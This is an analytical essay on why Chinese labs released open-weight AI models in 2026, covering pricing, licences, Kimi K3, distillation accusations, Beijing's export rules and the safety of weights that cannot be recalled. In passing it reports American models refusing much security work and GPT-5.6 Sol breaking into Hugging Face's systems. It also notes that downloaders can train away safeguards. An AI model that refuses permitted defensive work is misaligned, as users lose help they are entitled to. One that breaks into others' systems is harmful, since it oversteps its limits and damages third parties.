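| V4-Pro price, yuan per million tokens | New input | Output | Coding request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original list price, April | 12 | 24 | 0.72 |
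| After the 75% cut | 3 | 6 | 0.18 |
| From mid-August, busy hours | 9 | 27 | 0.59 |
| From mid-August, other hours | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.29 |

DeepSeek said it was raising prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that demand for computing power was outrunning supply.

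So the price cut is weak evidence about Chinese chips. DeepSeek had said in April that V4-Pro would get cheaper later in the year, as Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 chips, but the discount came within weeks. DeepSeek didn't say whether the supply of those chips was a factor, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). Analysts cited by Yicai's Zhang attributed the cut partly to cheaper Chinese hardware and partly to V4's design. With very long texts, V4 needs only 27% of its predecessor's computation, a saving that doesn't depend on who made the chips. V4 does show that Huawei's chips can run a large model, but the August price increase suggests that DeepSeek still didn't have enough chips, from Huawei or anyone else.

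Those analysts also saw the cut as a way to draw developers onto DeepSeek's platform. For an open-weight lab, a low price makes it hard for other hosts to undercut the lab, which then keeps a larger share of its model's use. Higher prices give those hosts more room to undercut it. DeepSeek evidently accepted that risk, because it released V4.1-Flash under the permissive MIT License in September (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

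### The move towards closed models, and Alibaba's reversal

In the spring of 2026 several labs seemed to be giving up on open models. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only on its own cloud, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued in April that the labs needed money. They had spent 2025 trying to match the attention R1 had won, but attention didn't pay for chips, and Chinese labs had far less capital than American ones. Investors from the Gulf, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, against roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected labs to keep releasing small open models to find customers abroad, while selling access to their best models through an API.

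Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, agreed about the pressure but expected a milder outcome. Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times in April that closing its most advanced models was one way for a company to escape the price war. But Thorbecke thought Chinese labs were more likely to mix open and closed releases than to abandon openness, because it had brought them so many users.

Some labs kept publishing weights but tightened the terms. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 allows free use only for non-commercial purposes, and a company needs written permission to sell a product or service built on the model, according to BestHub. Anyone can still download M2.7, but a rival host can't legally sell access to it without MiniMax's permission. Wang said such licences are an attempt to stop other companies from profiting from a model without paying the lab that trained it.

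The retreat from open weights didn't go as far as ChinaTalk expected. DeepSeek released V4's weights later in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then its strongest model, under the MIT License in June. Alibaba had always made its largest models, the Max series, available only through an API, but in August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

Alibaba kept that promise by the middle of the month, releasing the weights on Hugging Face as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The Qwen team describes them there as the first open release of a Max-class model. The open version handles only text and has to reason at length before every answer. The paid version on Alibaba's cloud, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images, can answer without that reasoning, and comes with built-in tools. Customers who need those features still have a reason to pay Alibaba.

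The licence also protects Alibaba's business. A company that sells access to the model, or a work assistant built on it, needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months, but companies that only use the model internally are exempt. The limit mainly affects large hosts and makers of AI assistants, which could otherwise take the most business from Alibaba. Alibaba also released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Most businesses will never sell AI services on a scale that reaches the $50 million limit, so eWeek overstates the case when it describes the small model as bait for developers who will "inevitably" reach that limit as they grow and move up to the large one.

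ChinaTalk was therefore right that the labs needed more revenue, but wrong that they would have to close their best models to get it. By August, Alibaba may also have had less to lose, because Moonshot had just released Kimi K3 and customers had another powerful open model available. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* reports that Alibaba was copying Moonshot's approach of taking a share of large users' revenue. Alibaba hadn't settled on a rate, according to Forkast, and was negotiating with companies that could use DeepSeek's models without paying a royalty.

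## July to December 2026: adoption abroad, US rivals and the Chinese government

### Kimi K3 and its reception

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot sold access for 11 days before publishing the weights and a technical report on 27 July. Alibaba later imitated the model's revenue-sharing licence.

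Independent testers put K3 close to the best American models. Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It came first on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the gap to the leaders, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

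Moonshot charged about a third of Fable 5's API price for K3, but the saving per task was smaller. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, found K3 "very token-hungry". If K3 needed twice as many tokens as Fable 5 for a task, for example, the task would cost about two-thirds as much.

Moonshot paused sign-ups because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Ma wrote on social media that it was "absolutely wild how much love Kimi got", and that this was "only made possible by the poor comms and decisions" of Silicon Valley labs over the past year.

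She didn't say which decisions she meant, but customers had several to complain about. For months Anthropic had let only approved partners use Mythos, a model it considered dangerously good at hacking. Then, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for a time. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a request from the White House. Even for customers with access, the American models refused a lot of security work. After GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because the closed models refused to help.

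Ma's "only" is too strong. Washington was behind some of these restrictions, and Chinese models were winning American customers well before K3. According to the newsletter China AI Dispatch, Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter rose from 11.5% at the start of 2026 to 45% by 7 July. The newsletter attributes the rise to cost, because American labs had switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token and some companies' AI bills had grown larger than their payrolls. The labs chose to make that switch, which supports part of Ma's point.

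Her comment is about why people welcomed K3, not why Moonshot published the weights. But the two are probably connected, because a free download attracts more users and publicity when the best closed models are expensive or hard to get.

### What the adoption figures measure

China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, People's Daily Online reported in November. State media had already given the same round number in July, so it is little use for judging recent growth. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's, according to the site's data, cited by Guangming Online. Neither figure measures how much people use a model after downloading it, so a bank that downloads Qwen once and runs it all year counts as one download.

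Token counts are better because they measure use. Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November, which put them first for the 29th week in a row. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models and can switch easily, so they are likely to care more about price than most buyers. The count excludes anyone using ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and every copy of an open model running on private machines. It also makes models that give longer answers look more popular.

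OpenRouter is small, too. It handles about 17 trillion tokens a day for Chinese models, while token use inside China exceeds 500 trillion a day, according to People's Daily Online. Even if all of those OpenRouter tokens came from abroad, they would equal only about 3% of domestic use. Much of the domestic total goes to closed models such as ByteDance's, but the comparison supports Ma's habit of starting with the home market.

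Overseas revenue would be the best test of whether openness pays, but there doesn't seem to be a published total. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), Cynthia Zhang, founding partner of the venture firm FutureX Capital, said that Chinese labs' sales were growing rapidly but unlikely to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's soon.

Zhang also cited Fireworks AI to show how much other companies can earn from these models. The Californian company runs Chinese open models for large businesses and has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, about the figure DeepSeek gave its own investors in September. Some of Fireworks' revenue may not come from Chinese models, but a licence like DeepSeek's wouldn't require it to share any of it.

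American software companies can benefit in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco startup behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5. In July, SpaceX was planning to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Heavy use abroad is therefore good evidence that Chinese models are useful, but much weaker evidence that their developers are making money.

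### The distillation dispute

A week after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Fable to develop K3. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and that the company had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, reproduces his post, which offered no evidence.

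They do cite some circumstantial evidence from others. K3 has identified itself as Claude when asked what it is. Another study found that the way an earlier Kimi model, K2, used software tools resembled Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, more closely than some Claude models resemble each other. Both findings suggest that text from Claude got into Kimi's training data, but neither shows how much it contributed or whether Moonshot collected it covertly. Claude's writing is widespread on the internet, so a lab can collect some by accident.

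China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and did not account for how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to these models. The timing argument is not very persuasive, since a lab can add another model's outputs late in training.

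K3's coding results are a better counterargument. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese labs advance simply by distilling American models. K3 beat Fable 5 on Arena's coding leaderboard, which would be surprising if Moonshot had only copied it. But a ranking can't show where the training data came from, so Moonshot may have distilled Fable and also done a lot of good work of its own.

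Kotasthane and colleagues treat distillation as one reason for open release, because a lab that spent less on training has less to recover. The saving may be real, but a lab would save just as much if it kept the model closed. They also cite an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million. Even after savings from distillation, that is a lot to spend on a model the lab gives away. Ma doesn't seem to include distillation in her explanation.

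### What Ma thinks the government wants

In October 2026 Ma told Leong that the Chinese government is not trying to build "a multi-trillion dollar AI behemoth". Speaking as if she were an official, she said the best outcome for society is for the best technology to survive and be "deployed at scale". It should also get steadily cheaper and run on China's own chips and software, so that foreigners can't interfere with it. In her account, the government doesn't want good companies to go bankrupt too early, but it doesn't need any of them to become enormously profitable.

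In the introduction, Leong writes that Ma attributes cheap AI to domestic competition, not to an export plan. Leong also summarises Ma's view that Chinese cities now act as service providers for startups, giving every company some basic support while the market determines which ones succeed.

Other evidence supports the point about local government. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator. Subsidies on that scale keep many competitors in business, which drives down prices.

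Ma doesn't mention open weights in her remarks about the government's aims, but they would likely help, because factories and hospitals can adopt a free model cheaply and no foreign supplier can switch off a copy on their own machines. BOE, a maker of display panels, built its factory model on Chinese open models and uses it for quality control and other work, according to People's Daily Online. If the government instead wanted a national champion with huge profits, it would have more reason to discourage labs from giving away their best models.

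Her account better explains why Beijing tolerates openness than why a particular lab chooses it. ByteDance operates under the same government as DeepSeek but has kept its main models closed.

### Xi's speech and the export rules

Days after K3's launch, Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and urged countries to encourage open source. While there, 29 countries agreed to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Xi described the organization as a move to "answer the call of the Global South", according to Human Rights in China (2026).

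This looks rather like an export plan, and Sebastian Mallaby, host of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, compared it to an AI version of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. But the timing fits Ma's account better. DeepSeek was publishing weights two years before this speech, and Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state had a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They suggest that Beijing may have noticed that open models were useful for diplomacy and then promoted a trend it hadn't started. Domestic competition therefore probably explains how Chinese AI became cheap and open, but by the time Ma spoke in October the government was also promoting it abroad.

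It's less clear how much the speech binds anyone. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, three staff writers interpreted its message to Chinese labs differently. Irene Zhang thought Xi was signalling a general direction, without instructing regulators. Lily Ottinger thought he might be reassuring researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Aqib Zakaria suspected that some labs wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to. If Zakaria is right, political pressure explains some of the openness of late 2026, perhaps including Alibaba's return to open weights in August. There is no direct evidence of such pressure, and Alibaba also had commercial reasons.

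Other officials were meanwhile considering limits. Over the previous month, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Nusca (2026) noted in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The Financial Times later reported that regulators had asked whether foreigners should still be able to download weights freely. Trivium China, in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), interpreted this as Beijing wanting the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington already had over Mythos.

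The draft rules that followed on 16 October were mild. They cover 23 AI technologies but exclude access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would need no licence. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, so the new regime has not stopped leading labs from releasing large models.

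Under the draft, a Chinese lab could sell API access abroad without any export paperwork but might have to register before publishing weights. That extra step makes more sense for a government that wants cheap AI at home and control over sensitive technology, much as Ma describes, than for one whose main goal is to spread open models around the world.

### The case for a deliberate strategy

Several analysts nevertheless see a plan. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) argues that Beijing is prioritising cheap, open-weight models that it can export through diplomacy, because the country whose systems everyone uses may matter more than the one with the most powerful model. Osaji's evidence includes central control over where companies build data centres, which is meant to lower costs, but lower costs help closed models just as much. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*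 (2026) also describes China as focused on spreading cheap open models, but attributes this to constraints, chiefly US export controls. The two goals it identifies for the policy, low-cost AI and technological independence, are nearly the same as those Ma identifies.

Ngor Luong makes the strongest claim in a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong calls China's openness "a coherent doctrine" with two loops. In the digital loop, developers around the world improve open models. In the physical loop, Chinese factories and logistics companies use the models and generate data that helps improve the next ones. Kotasthane and colleagues note that export controls on training chips can't do much about the physical loop. That loop is largely domestic, though, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials designed it or manufacturers simply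 adopted a cheap tool.

A related theory is that open models are meant to ruin American labs' business. A free model that is good enough for most work limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less money for research. The effect seems real. An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*).

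But that effect may not be the motive, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has given a more ordinary one. In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, he said that releasing a leading model would "very likely be irrational" but that laggards might do it. In August 2025, after releasing K2, he said openness was partly a belief and partly a market strategy. He said it didn't improve the base model but helped to find customers, such as a startup that wanted to build a legal assistant on K2.

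Moonshot's pricing also fits a company that wants revenue. K3 costs more than earlier Chinese open models, and its licence lets Moonshot claim a share of large hosts' income. A lab that mainly wanted to force down American prices would want those hosts to charge as little as possible. In *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, likewise says that Americans misunderstand what drives Chinese AI companies. Lee has an interest in making the industry look commercial rather than political, but Moonshot's behaviour supports his claim.

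Yang's 2024 remark also suggests how the openness might end. If labs release weights because they are behind, a Chinese lab that took a clear lead would have much less reason to release its own. Kotasthane and colleagues also expect the state to become more restrictive, probably from late 2028. By then, they argue, fewer labs may remain and more foreign customers may depend on Chinese clouds. They think delayed releases of the best models are more likely than a complete ban.

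### Weights that can't be recalled

The main safety objection to open-weight releases is that they are permanent. If a closed model turns out to help criminals break into power stations, its developer can block those users or switch it off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do neither, and users can train away its safeguards. Zakaria told ChinaTalk that China seems to have no system for catching a dangerous model before a lab publishes it, "and then once it's out, it's out". Irene Zhang was less worried because she thought the internet regulator was probably in close contact with the labs and probably knew what their models could do.

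Ottinger got the impression from talking to Chinese researchers that labs would make their models only as safe as the law required, partly because they are short of computing power. The October draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ban could stop a future release, but it couldn't recall a model already on servers around the world.

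There are reasonable replies. ChinaTalk credits Kevin Xu with the argument that running a model as large as K3 takes about a dozen specialised chips and a couple of million dollars. This keeps out most amateurs, though not a well-funded gang or a hostile government. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, and they may fix flaws faster than attackers find them. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, judged that K3 was still less capable at hacking than Mythos. That makes K3 less alarming, but if the gap really is only a few months, its successors may soon be as capable as Mythos is now.

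Ma doesn't answer this objection in her available interviews and posts. The closest she comes is in the interview with Leong, where she is optimistic about using AI to defend against bad actors. Someone could share that optimism about AI in general and still want labs to keep their most dangerous models closed. Her complaint about Silicon Valley's "poor comms" may mean that she thinks American labs exaggerated the risks, but she hasn't said so outright, as Lambert has about Anthropic.
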